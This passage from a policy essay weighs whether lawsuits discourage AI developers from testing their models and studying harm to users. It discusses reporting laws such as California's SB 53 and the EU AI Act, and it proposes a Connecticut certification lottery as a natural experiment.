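Developers might keep publishing despite a chilling effect if they had a stronger incentive to publish, perhaps to win business customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. A developer can win over some of them by publishing good test results, but few of them will ask whether its chatbot makes teenagers lonely.

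Staff are another source of pressure on AI developers. Researchers can easily find work at a rival, and if WIRED's account is right, OpenAI lost some because it held back their findings. This pressure could protect research on users as well as tests of models, as long as the company has hired people who care about that research.

Reporting laws explain part of the record since 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It penalises developers that don't comply but creates no new liability for harm, as *The Conscience Fallacy* points out. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have written safety protocols. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and report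 serious incidents.

OpenAI's 2023 report came before these laws, so they can't explain it. They probably don't explain the company's figures on distressed users either. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and it defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage of more than $1bn. The EU's duty to report serious incidents doesn't require a developer to publish how many of its users are suicidal.

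Before METR's arrangement, Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could use developers' commitments to governments as a reason to hold them to a duty of care. Breaking a promise to test would then increase a developer's liability, so it may be hard to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the law.

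The lawsuits may also be too recent for outsiders to see much of their effect. The Raine suit is 16 months old, and the verdicts against Meta are less than nine months old. Meta's researchers wrote about their lawyers' advice in November 2022, and the public learned of it in October 2025. If OpenAI's lawyers gave similar advice soon after the Raine suit, outsiders might not find out until 2028.

So the record is reasonable evidence that lawsuits haven't stopped the leading developers from testing their models. It is much weaker evidence about research on users, where the theory predicts a stronger deterrent effect and a cancelled study would leave little trace.

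### A lottery in Connecticut

No published data isolate the effect of liability on AI developers' research. OpenAI and xAI differ in many ways besides the number of people suing them, and the lawsuits came in the same months as new laws, new models and bad press.

Connecticut may offer a better comparison. In 2026 it passed a law that lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify AI companies, and Weil reports that certification will help a company in court without fully shielding it. If more companies applied than the certifiers could handle, the state could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then count the studies of harm to users that the companies that won and lost the lottery each started over the next two years. Without a lottery, comparing certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because the companies that apply will probably be the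 more careful ones.

The test would work best for companies that do most of their business in Connecticut, since a company like OpenAI would still face lawsuits in the other 49 states. The certifiers would also have to avoid requiring research on users, or the lottery would measure the effect of that requirement instead of legal protection. And each company would have to show researchers its list of studies, including the ones it cancelled.
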